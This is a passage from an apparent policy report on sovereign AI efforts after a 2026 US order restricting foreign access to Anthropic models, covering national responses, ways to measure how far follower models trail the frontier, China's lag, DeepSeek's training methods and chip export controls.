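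India had more at stake commercially because it was Anthropic's second-largest market. The government asked NITI Aayog, its policy think tank, to find the gaps in the country's AI strategy, according to the Free Press Journal. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* describes proposals for a $5 billion fund and calls to adopt open-source models. But Outlook Business reports that Nandan Nilekani, co-founder of the software company Infosys, and N. Chandrasekaran, chairman of the Tata group, would rather India build applications than frontier models.

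In July S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's IT ministry, said the government could test critical code with other models "around 60-70% as capable as Mythos". There is no standard scale for such a percentage, but the remark shows the wish to avoid depending on a foreign supplier. Krishnan was describing a fallback, which can be much less capable than the best model and still serve that purpose.

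South Korea lost access to Mythos days after gaining it. Lim Jong-in of Korea University argued that the country should first use its strength in semiconductors to remain a trusted partner, since no advanced model runs without chips. He doubted that the government's programme to train models from scratch could produce replacements for the leading foreign ones, but thought it would strengthen the domestic industry (Nam, 2026, *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*).

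The Japanese government seemed less alarmed. At the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026), a journalist noted the minister's earlier post saying that the understanding between the Japanese and American finance ministries had not changed. Japan is also preparing alternatives. The Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models* describes plans to test models from five Japanese companies in government work, using a Japanese cloud service. The agency wants models that fit Japanese vocabulary and cultural values, so independence is only part of the motive.

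### Two quick substitutes

About two weeks after the order, the Tokyo company Sakana AI offered an alternative called Fugu, and the Chinese security company 360 offered one called Tulongfeng (Constantin, 2026, *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*).

Fugu coordinates several existing models, and Sakana presented it as matching Fable 5 on benchmarks without having trained a frontier model itself. This is evidence that combining models can make up for the lack of a frontier model on such tests. But if those models run on foreign servers, Sakana still depends on foreign suppliers that could refuse service, though on several instead of one. Having several suppliers helps when one model becomes unavailable, as in June, but helps less if a government restricts a whole class of models.

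360 says its tool for finding software vulnerabilities, Tulongfeng, rivals Mythos, but it made that claim when most people who might have compared the two had no access to Mythos. If the claim were true, a Chinese company would have caught up with Mythos Preview in under three months, well ahead of Anthropic's forecast. Both companies had probably started work by 12 June, so the order probably did more to bring them customers than to prompt them to build.

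### What began before June

Many of the programmes that appeared in the news as responses to the shutdown were older.

| Place | Before 12 June | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Technological sovereignty package, 3 June | Calls for cooperation and joint investment |
| Canada | "AI for All" strategy, 4 June | Carney's call to diversify |
| United Kingdom | £500 million Sovereign AI Fund | New calls to build British models |
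| India | IndiaAI Mission, from 2024 | NITI Aayog review; proposals for a $5 billion fund |
| South Korea | National foundation model project | Talks on a response |

The European package is the largest of these, with a target of €422 billion in investment over ten years, though the Commission has not confirmed how it will be financed. Canada's $2.3 billion strategy, which includes a national supercomputer, had already described dependence on foreign cloud providers as a weakness. Britain's fund had already been announced by two days after the order, according to *Who pulls the plug* (2026) by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

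India's effort is the hardest to put a date on. On 16 June, Business Today (2026) reported that the country was speeding up AI development by backing 12 projects after the ban. The government could hardly have chosen 12 projects in the four days between the ban and the report, so most of the selection must have come earlier.

CNAS's data also suggest that the movement was well under way before the June order. Governments announced more AI infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. The order gave governments a vivid example to cite and strengthened the case for spending more, but it did not give rise to these programmes. Earlier causes included American tariffs and the demand that Denmark surrender Greenland, which Nolan counts among the reasons Europeans had come to see their dependence as a weakness.

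### Does sovereignty only move the dependence?

Most of these projects still rely on the United States, the country whose power they are meant to guard against. More than three fifths of the infrastructure and model projects in CNAS's index disclose at least one foreign partner, and four fifths of those involve an American company, so about half of all the projects have a known American partner. The true share is probably higher, since some governments do not name their suppliers. Nvidia alone provides the chips for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects.

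Models follow a similar pattern. Of 25 projects that disclose which existing model they build on, 14 use Llama, from the American company Meta. CNAS concludes that building a national data centre to escape American cloud companies only moves a country's dependence to another layer of American technology. An Indian technology founder said in Entrepreneur India's *Anthropic Ban Sparks India Inc.’s Call for Sovereign AI* that just entering the frontier contest would cost more than $100 billion, and that India could not get all the chips it needed even if it had the money.

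Projects may be starting to rely somewhat less on foreign partners. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 percent at the index's release in April 2026 to 37 percent in its August update, although some of the newer projects may not have chosen their suppliers yet.

The objection is correct about where the dependence goes, but some kinds of dependence are more dangerous than others. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 on the evening of the order. If the United States instead stopped selling chips to a country, the chips already installed there would keep working, and the government would have months or years to negotiate or find another source. A downloaded Llama model, though American, would also have kept running in June. A country is therefore safer relying on a supplier for occasional purchases than for a daily service, even when the supplier is the same.

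Partial control also improves a country's bargaining position. A government with a tolerable fallback can refuse bad terms, and one that supplies something in return, as South Korea does with memory chips, can ensure that the other side also loses something if it refuses to deal. CNAS accepts a version of this argument, finding that for most countries sovereign AI means choosing which dependencies to keep.

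The value of a fallback depends on the task. For translating documents or answering citizens' questions, a model some months behind the frontier may do nearly as well, and Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford doubts that closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify an all-out race. A fallback is less useful in cybersecurity, because a bank that searches its code with the second-best model may miss flaws that an attacker with the best one will find. Foreign governments had the most trouble getting that kind of model.

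## What counts as matching a frontier model

A government that presents a national model as a rival to the world's best is making claims about who built it and how good it is. These claims need separate tests, because a team can train a model from scratch and end up with a mediocre one, or get an excellent score within weeks by building on somebody else's model.

### Training from scratch

A developer that trains from scratch sets all of a model's weights itself, starting from random values. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes what this involved for SK Telecom, the South Korean phone company that leads the A.X consortium. The team planned to use 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips for about 75 days and chose the model's size to fit that amount of computation. It built a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, for Korean and four other languages, and assembled about 10 trillion tokens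 of web pages, code, books and other documents. Pretraining began with 7 trillion tokens of general text, moved on to harder material such as science and reasoning problems, and finished with long documents. Post-training followed, and the whole project took about four months.

The plan would use about 1.8 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, renting the chips would cost about $5.5 million, excluding experiments, failed runs, data and salaries.

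With 33 billion active parameters (N) and 10 trillion training tokens (D), the rule of thumb for training compute, C ≈ 6ND, gives:

C ≈ 6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

SK Telecom's own budget, which it calculated from the speed of its chips, was slightly higher, at 2.5 × 10²⁴.

Frontier developers rarely publish such figures, but in December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A.X K1 took about a fiftieth of that number. At the planned speed, SK Telecom's 1,024 chips would have needed eight years to perform 10²⁶ operations, which would have cost about $220 million at $3 per chip per hour.

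Some Claude models used considerably less than the ceiling, so the gap to those is smaller. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes that the figure includes post-training, and a commenter adds that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models may still have used more. Our World in Data's highest estimate for any model is about 9.4 × 10²⁶, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which is nearly 500 times the figure for A.X K1.

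A model's capability is not proportional to its training compute. SK Telecom trained A.X K2 with the same number of active parameters as A.X K1 but on fewer tokens, about 8.5 trillion, so its estimated training compute was lower. Yet the *A.X K2 Technical Report* gives gains of more than 30 percentage points on some benchmarks. The team credits better data, which it selected from a pool of about 16 trillion tokens.

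Post-training can matter as much as pretraining. Researchers judge pretraining by its loss, a measure of how well the raw model compresses text (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Three successive Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal index of capability tests, according to Radar Digital. A follower could therefore equal a leader's pretraining and still have a clearly weaker model.

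Anthropic no longer considers the 10²⁶-operation threshold reliable for identifying capable models. Since June, it has proposed that regulators start supervising large developers' models at 10²⁵ operations instead, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A.X K1 would fall below that threshold too.

A developer that trains a model from scratch still depends on its chip supplier, and usually on other developers' published work. SK Telecom used an attention design published by DeepSeek, and had open models, including some of its own, rewrite source texts as step-by-step reasoning to train A.X K1. For A.X K2, it took most of its English web text from a collection that Nvidia gives away. None of this breaks the definition, which concerns only the weights. Nobody can take the material back, but a developer that relies on it will want newer material for its next model.

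Even a model's weights can be a borderline case. The Korean company Upstage started about 2.3 percent of Solar Open 2's parameters from the values in its own previous model, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). This doesn't make Upstage dependent on anyone else, but using the same share from a foreign model could have conflicted with South Korea's rule that national models must be trained from scratch.

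### Working from another developer's model

The most common shortcut is to download an open-weight model and train it further. The team continues pretraining on raw text, typically in its own language, and then does its own post-training. Some teams do only one of the two.

*Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) describes SEA-LION, a Singapore government project with a budget of about $52 million to build models for 11 Southeast Asian languages. The team trained its first models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, from scratch on 980 billion tokens. It then adapted Meta's Llama 3 for the second version and Google's Gemma 2 for the third.

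By the formula, Singapore's largest early model took about 4 × 10²² operations to train. Meta has said that it trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, which comes to about 7 × 10²³ operations for the version with 8 billion parameters. By switching to Llama 3, which it could download, the Singaporean team inherited about 17 times as much pretraining as it had done itself. The team's second version generally beat other open models in the region's languages.

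Budgets for this route can be small. Taiwan spent $7.4 million on TAIDE, a family of models built on Llama, and CNAS's index of sovereign projects accepts model projects with as little as $250,000 of public money.

The team inherits the base model's size, design and licence terms, and still relies on that model's developer for a successor. It may also inherit the model's opinions and factual claims. Chavez describes a separate Taiwanese model, from the national academy, that gave the date of National Day as 1 October, which is China's national day, not Taiwan's. The developers blamed unexpected uses and the tendency of language models to make things up, but Chavez thinks training data from China probably contributed.

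Distillation copies a model's behaviour instead of its weights. The developer writes many questions, sends them to a stronger model (the teacher), throws out the bad answers and trains its own model (the student) on the rest. If the teacher's weights are open, the student can also learn from the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which carries more information than a single answer.

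Training a model on a better model's answers can be very cheap. At $10 per million tokens, a million answers of 5,000 tokens each would give a developer 5 billion tokens of training data for $50,000, though it would still need a base model to train on them. It would also need access to a better model every time it wanted to improve this way. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors, and the US and Chinese governments are now arguing about the practice.

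However, the word "distillation" in a technical report is not evidence of such copying, because a developer can use its own models as teachers instead of relying on another developer's. Upstage trained twelve specialist models and distilled them into Solar Open 2, much as DeepSeek did for V4.

A developer can also leave training to others and combine their finished models, as Sakana AI did with Fugu. A coordinating program sends each request to the model most likely to handle it well, or sends it to several models and chooses among their answers. If two models each solve 70 of 100 problems, and 55 of those problems are the same, they solve 85 between them. A system that always picked the right answer would then beat a frontier model that solves 80. Picking the right answer is easy in programming, where software can test the code by running it, but hard in tasks such as legal advice, where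 no automatic check exists.

The combiner avoids the cost of pretraining but pays for every model it consults on each request. It also depends on the suppliers of all those models, unless it runs open-weight models on its own machines.

### The copies of GPT-3

The first national and corporate efforts to reproduce a frontier language model followed GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020 without releasing the weights. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. Ben Cottier traced these efforts in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies published by Rethink Priorities in 2022.

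| Model | Developer | Months after GPT-3 (approximate) | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind, Google's laboratory in London | 7 | Better |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | 12 | Uncertain |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs, Israel | 12 | Similar |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur, China | 17 | Probably similar, in Chinese |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, China | 19 | Probably similar, in Chinese |
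| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI, an international collective | 20 | Worse |
| OPT-175B | Meta, United States | 23 | Equal |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, China | 26 | Probably better |

The evidence behind these rows is uneven. Cottier gave HyperCLOVA only a 50 percent chance of being at least as powerful as GPT-3, because estimates of its training compute differed tenfold. He inferred how powerful the two Chinese models listed at 17 and 19 months were mainly from their training compute, without comparing their performance.

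Two of these projects tried to replicate GPT-3 itself, and only Meta's succeeded. Cottier counted a model as a replication only if it had the same architecture, was trained from random starting weights, and performed within 2 percent of the original on the same benchmarks. EleutherAI, which had little money and relied on donated computing power, ended up with a much smaller model. A Chinese group that included Huawei also fell short with PanGu-α, which had 207 billion parameters, more than GPT-3, but used only about a sixth of GPT-3's training compute.

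Copying was much cheaper than going first. Cottier estimated that the final training run cost OpenAI about $12 million and Meta $1.7 million. Including experiments and failed attempts, computing cost them $49 million and $6 million. OpenAI's core team had 25 people and Meta's had 11. Much of the saving came from newer chips, and free software for spreading a training run across many chips also helped.

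Money for computing power was the main obstacle, followed by experienced staff, though each could partly make up for a lack of the other. Cottier estimated that with a computing budget of $2 million, only the three to seven best laboratories had the skill to build such a model. With $10 million, a team had room for more mistakes, and four people with two years of relevant experience between them might have managed. He was 85 percent confident that no university, very small company or state laboratory had built one on its own. States helped mostly with funding. French public agencies, for example, gave more than $3 million worth of computing time to BLOOM, an international project that the company Hugging Face started.

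DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers. According to Cottier, they had been slow to see how useful a model like GPT-3 would be, and the publicity around GPT-3 changed that. A follower today already knows that large models are worth building.

GPT-3's lead was therefore 7 months if measured to the first better model, or 23 months if measured to the first deliberate copy. By the time the copy was made, it was no longer at the frontier, because Google had published PaLM, a much stronger model, a month earlier.

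### What national projects do now

CNAS's index of government-backed projects outside the United States and China shows how many trained their own models and how many used somebody else's. Its account of the method, *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), labels a model "trained from scratch" if the project trained new base weights. Otherwise it records what the developers did to the existing model: fine-tuning, continued pretraining, reinforcement learning or compression, which includes distillation. If they disclose none of these, it labels the model "deployed".

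In June 2026 the index contained about 63 model projects. Of these, 21 were trained from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024, and another 25 named the model they built on. The remaining 17 or so disclosed no base and did not count as trained from scratch. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) gives the from-scratch share as about 40 percent, but 21 out of 63 is a third.

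Three fifths of the foreign base models are American. Chinese ones were largely absent before 2025 but now appear in six countries, including Egypt, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates.

CNAS says that all 21 models lag far behind the frontier, and about two thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters. The count is good evidence only that more countries are learning to train models, because a tiny model adds as much to it as A.X K2 does.

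### Measuring the distance

Lag in months is the most natural measure of how far behind a model is. It is the time since the best model in the world first reached the follower's score. Epoch AI, whose index combines many benchmarks, finds that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, a model 7 points below the frontier is about six months behind.

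The conversion from points to months depends on how fast the frontier is moving. Models without such reasoning have improved by only 6 points a year on the same index, and at that rate a 7-point gap would equal 14 months.

Small lags are also hard to measure. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 144.6, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 142.6 to 147.3. That interval spans the equivalent of four months of progress at the frontier, so an announcement that one country is six weeks behind another warrants caution.

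The measured lag also depends on which dates are compared. Cottier estimated that OpenAI held back its GPT-3 paper for about four months and DeepMind held back its Gopher paper for about nine, so using publication dates would misstate the gap between the two models. The same problem exists now because the leading American laboratories have stronger models than those they sell. Comparing release dates shows how long customers have to wait for an equivalent model, but may understate how far behind the developer is.

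Governments often prefer a percentage of the leader's score, because it makes a simple target. South Korea, for instance, asked its national developers to reach 95 percent of the performance of leading models. The trouble is that the leader's score keeps changing. In this invented example, the follower releases a model and then leaves it alone:

| Time | Follower's score | Leader's score | Follower's share |
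|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 66.5 | 70 | 95% |
| Six months later | 66.5 | 80 | 83% |
| One year later | 66.5 | 95 | 70% |

The follower's model is as useful as before, but it has gone from near parity with the leader to 70 percent. To stay at 95 percent, it would have had to reach about 90, a gain almost as large as the leader's. A target of this kind needs to specify which leader and on which date. A patient government will eventually match a fixed model, but it has to keep spending to match a leader that keeps improving.

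Percentages can also make a large difference look small. If the leader answers 98 percent of a test correctly and the follower 93 percent, the follower has 95 percent of the leader's score but makes 3.5 times as many mistakes. For a program that carries out long tasks unattended, the number of mistakes matters more, because one mistake can ruin the result.

On some scales, expressing one model's score as a percentage of another's is meaningless. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's small o1-mini model has 93 percent of the score of o3, which was released seven months later. The percentage is that high only because scores on the index happen to lie far above zero. Subtracting 100 from every score would leave the gaps in points unchanged but reduce o1-mini's percentage to 78.

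The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which many developers quote, averages benchmarks in areas such as science, coding and the use of software tools. Artificial Analysis, an independent company, runs the tests itself, so the results are easier to compare than those that developers report for their own models. But an average hides a model's strengths and weaknesses. A model that scores 90 in mathematics and 50 in tool use has the same average as one that scores 70 in both, but the two are not equally suited to automating office work. Artificial Analysis also replaces tests that have become too easy, which can change how close a trailing model's score is to the leader's, so comparisons over time have to use a single version of the index.

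Models can also be compared by user preference, without a fixed set of questions. On LMArena, a public website, people type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64 percent of the time. CNAS uses LMArena's ranking to identify the world's top models.

Votes reflect tone, clarity and fluency, which matter to a country that wants a model to sound natural in its own language. They are weaker evidence about difficult work, because most voters cannot check a proof or a long program. Developers can also tune models to win votes, as Meta did in 2025 when it entered a conversational version of Llama 4 that differed from the one it released.

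Adoption, meaning how many people or organizations use a model, comes closest to what most governments ultimately want, but it is a weaker measure of quality. Governments favour Llama, although most of the best open models are now Chinese, because they had built on Llama before the better models arrived and some distrust Chinese ones. A weak model can also gain users if it does one job well. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss model trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that it translates them better than Meta's Llama Scout.

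Since these measures disagree, a claim to have matched the frontier is most convincing when it includes the model's lag on a broad set of tests that someone else ran. The other figures help show what kind of match it is.

### Scores that flatter a follower

All test scores become less informative once developers know the questions. Benchmarks circulate on the web, so their questions and answers can accidentally end up in a model's training data. A developer under pressure to hit a target may also deliberately train on very similar questions.

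Even a modest share of leaked test questions can make a follower look much closer to the leader than it is. Suppose a follower can solve 60 percent of the problems in a test on which the leader scores 70. If a fifth of the questions were in its training data and it has memorized the answers, it gets all of those right and 60 percent of the rest, and scores 68. Its share of the leader's score rises from 86 to 97 percent with no change in its ability. Leaders can benefit from leaked questions too, but a follower with an official target has a particular reason to prepare for the tests that will be used to judge whether it has met that target.

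The South Korean government's K-AI leaderboard scores models on a private set of questions, according to *CHERRY* (2026), a paper about a small Korean model. This keeps models from memorizing the exact questions, though developers can still train them on the same types of problem.

Developers can also choose comparisons that suit them. Upstage reports that Solar Open 2 essentially matches DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model more than six times its size, on a test of Korean office work. Upstage's previous model scored 3.4 on that test, and the new one scores 86.8. Upstage had made this kind of work the main target for the new model, so the jump is good evidence that a small developer can catch up on a task it prioritizes, but poor evidence about anything else. Upstage also says the model needs to get better at checking its own work.

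Distillation creates a subtler problem, because the student does acquire some of the teacher's abilities. It acquires them best on the kinds of questions the developer chose to ask. If those questions resemble the benchmarks, the student can score close to the teacher on the tests but fall much further behind on unfamiliar or very long tasks. Problems written after training ended are a better check than well-known ones.

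Even a student model that passes such a check may have a misleadingly short lag. A developer that releases a distilled model three months after each new American one will look three months behind every year. If it lost access to its teacher models, the relevant number would be how long it needs to make the next advance without them, which no benchmark measures.

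## China: a fast follower with less computing power

The best Chinese models are roughly four to eight months behind the best American models on sale. No other country comes as close, and Chinese developers have far fewer chips than American ones. As fast followers, they let American laboratories work out how to achieve a new capability, then match it soon afterwards, usually at lower cost.

### Four months or eight

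Epoch AI has the longest record of the gap. It found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese score on its index of combined benchmarks and measures how long ago the leading American model was last at that level, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4. In December 2025 it was about eight months, because no Chinese model had surpassed OpenAI's o3, released that April.

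A lag defined this way grows by a day every day until a Chinese developer releases something better, and then drops suddenly. Estimates made in the week of a big Chinese release therefore tend to be low.

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of only four months from January to May 2026. In practice, this compares Chinese models with American ones. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 20 April, scored 151.6. The best American models had scored about 150 until Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so K2.6 was five months behind when it was released. But the confidence interval for its score runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which is consistent with anything from parity to a lag of more than eight months.

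The average gap in 2026 was 8 index points, which would equal seven months at the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year. The actual lag was shorter because the American frontier rose faster than usual, by about 9 points between mid-November and late April.

The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, arrived at a longer lag. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind, level with GPT-5. It used a method from school examinations, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together:

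probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI then rescales ability so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro got 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

V4 Pro looked only about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report. CAISI's scores on individual tests show where the rest of the gap comes from.

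| Test | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 97% | 100% |
| PhD-level science questions (GPQA) | 90% | 96% |
| Abstract puzzles, not public (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs in another language, not public (PortBench) | 44% | 78% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive) | about 32% | 71% |

The models score almost equally on well-known question sets but far apart on unpublished tests and long practical tasks. Leaked questions could explain part of this, but the gap also appears on hacking challenges that are public, so V4 Pro is probably also weaker at tasks with many steps. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, so it could not have picked unflattering ones afterwards. Its choice of subjects still affects the total, because cybersecurity, where Chinese models are weak, counts for a fifth of it.

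Later Chinese models came closer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June by the Beijing company Z.ai, was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier. In cybersecurity it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier.

On 16 July, Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a user-judged test of building web pages. Analysts told the South China Morning Post that the gap could shrink to weeks (Shen, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, 2026). On Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 but Fable 5 on only 12 (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). Mowshowitz thought K3 was at least four months behind overall, and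 most likely six.

A week after the launch, British and American government testers published results on K3's hacking skills (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They tested it on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. K3 never managed to use one to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

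Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds that it equals Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 was released in June, so the lag is about four months, or five if counted to November, when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights. But K3.1 Pro is still 11 to 12 points below the top closed models on the Artificial Analysis index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

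| Estimate | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Best Chinese and American models, many benchmarks | 7 (range 4–14) |
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Best open and closed models, same index | 4 |
| DeepSeek, April 2026 | V4 Pro, reasoning only | 3–6 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | V4 Pro, five subjects, some private tests | 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, mostly the same tests | 6 |
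| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, hacking only | 4–5 |

Claims of near parity usually rest on a different measure. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one, according to Caixin Global (2026). Earlier editions calculated such percentages from ratings based on users' votes. If this one did too, the gap is about 40 points on a rating near 1,500, and the American model would win 56 percent of votes between the two. A difference that users barely notice in everyday conversation can become large in a 32-step task, so both findings can be true.

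### What DeepSeek did with 2,048 chips

DeepSeek, owned by the founder of the Hangzhou hedge fund High-Flyer, showed in December 2024 how much a small team could do with restricted hardware. It trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed for China after the first American export controls. The H800 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with neighbouring chips less than half as fast. DeepSeek therefore had to reduce both the arithmetic and the traffic between chips, and its technical report describes how.

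V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. In most of its layers, a routing component picks eight of 256 sub-networks, called experts, to process each token. The experts sit on different machines, so routing sends data across the network. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four machines, and wrote software that moves data for one batch of text while the chips do arithmetic on another. It also did most of the heavy arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which halves the data to store and move. Rounding errors can build up and spoil the training, so DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small blocks and kept sensitive steps at higher precision.

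V3 also needs less memory when it runs. To write the next token, a transformer uses numbers it has stored for every earlier one. A conventional design with V3's 128 attention heads would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 stores a compressed version with 576 numbers, about 57 times fewer, and reconstructs what it needs. The same chips can therefore serve many more users or handle much longer documents.

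DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual rule of thumb. Epoch AI estimates 3.4 × 10²⁴, about a sixth of its figure for GPT-4. Yet an updated version of V3 scored 136.5 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 125.8 for GPT-4. DeepSeek could draw on 21 months of progress across the field since GPT-4, so not all of the reduction in computing came from its own inventions.

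The famous cost of V3, $5.6 million, comes from multiplying the hours of chip use by an assumed rental price of $2.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| Extending the model to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.58 million |

DeepSeek stated plainly that the $5.6 million figure for V3 left out earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries, data and buying the chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, though the company used them for much more than V3. The $5.6 million figure was real, but that amount would not have been enough to start a company like DeepSeek.

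In January 2025 DeepSeek turned the V3 base model into R1, which reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI had shown such a model, o1, four months earlier without explaining how it was trained. DeepSeek found that a simple form of reinforcement learning was enough. For each problem the model writes a group of answers, a program marks them right or wrong, and each answer gets a value relative to its group:

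value = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose four of 16 answers are right and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an adjusted score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely. Comparing answers with each other saves memory and computation because it doesn't need a second large model to judge them, which older methods commonly required.

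A trial version that learned only in this way, called R1-Zero, improved its score on a mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 percent. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek began R1's training with a few thousand readable examples and added further rounds. R1 roughly matched o1 in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek later said this stage cost $294,000, on top of the cost of V3.

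DeepSeek wiped $1 trillion off US technology shares, according to Gul (2026) in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. But DeepSeek had published its methods, so American laboratories could adopt them and run them on many more chips. An efficient follower gets closer to the frontier only while it improves faster than the leaders.

DeepSeek has kept working on efficiency. Its V3.2 model, released in December 2025, reduces computation on long texts by limiting each token's attention to at most 2,048 selected earlier tokens. DeepSeek continued this work with V4 and V4.1 Flash in 2026. Moonshot has instead scaled up. Its Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as V4 Pro. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights would fill the memory of ten Nvidia H200 chips, so few of the people free to download K3 can run it.

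### The shortage of chips

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. The United States has tightened and eased those bans several times.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States bars sales of the A100 and H100; Nvidia makes slower-connected versions for China, including the H800 |
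| October 2023 | The ban extends to those versions; Nvidia offers the H20, with about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration stops H20 sales |
| July 2025 | It lets them resume; Chinese officials then discourage companies from buying |
| December 2025 | Trump agrees to sales of the much faster H200, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government |
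| November 2026 | Washington moves against smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad |

Each early version of the US export rules still allowed Chinese developers to buy a useful AI chip. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, which could be legally exported to China for about a year. The H20 is slower at arithmetic than the H100 but has faster memory, so it is well suited to running trained models.

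Huawei's Ascend chips are the leading Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a study for Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) find that Huawei makes fewer and slower chips than Nvidia and will produce about 1/25 as much total computing power. Huawei plans to put more computing power into each chip, link more chips together and improve its software. Somala and Bye expect large gains by 2030 but think Huawei is unlikely to catch up, because the export controls restrict its most important ways of expanding production.

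Huawei compensates for its slower chips by linking many of them together. Its newest design connects 15,488 chips with optical cables. But *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company has put off selling its AI chips worldwide because it cannot meet demand at home. Governments hoping for a source of chips independent of both Nvidia and American export policy will have to wait.

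Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI sites in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) use satellite images and public documents to estimate that it has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI equipment, about as much as the original Colossus cluster in Tennessee needed in early 2025. Its computing power is only about 7 percent of that of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, and Cottier and Bye expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei's chips do less computing per watt, and there are too few of them.

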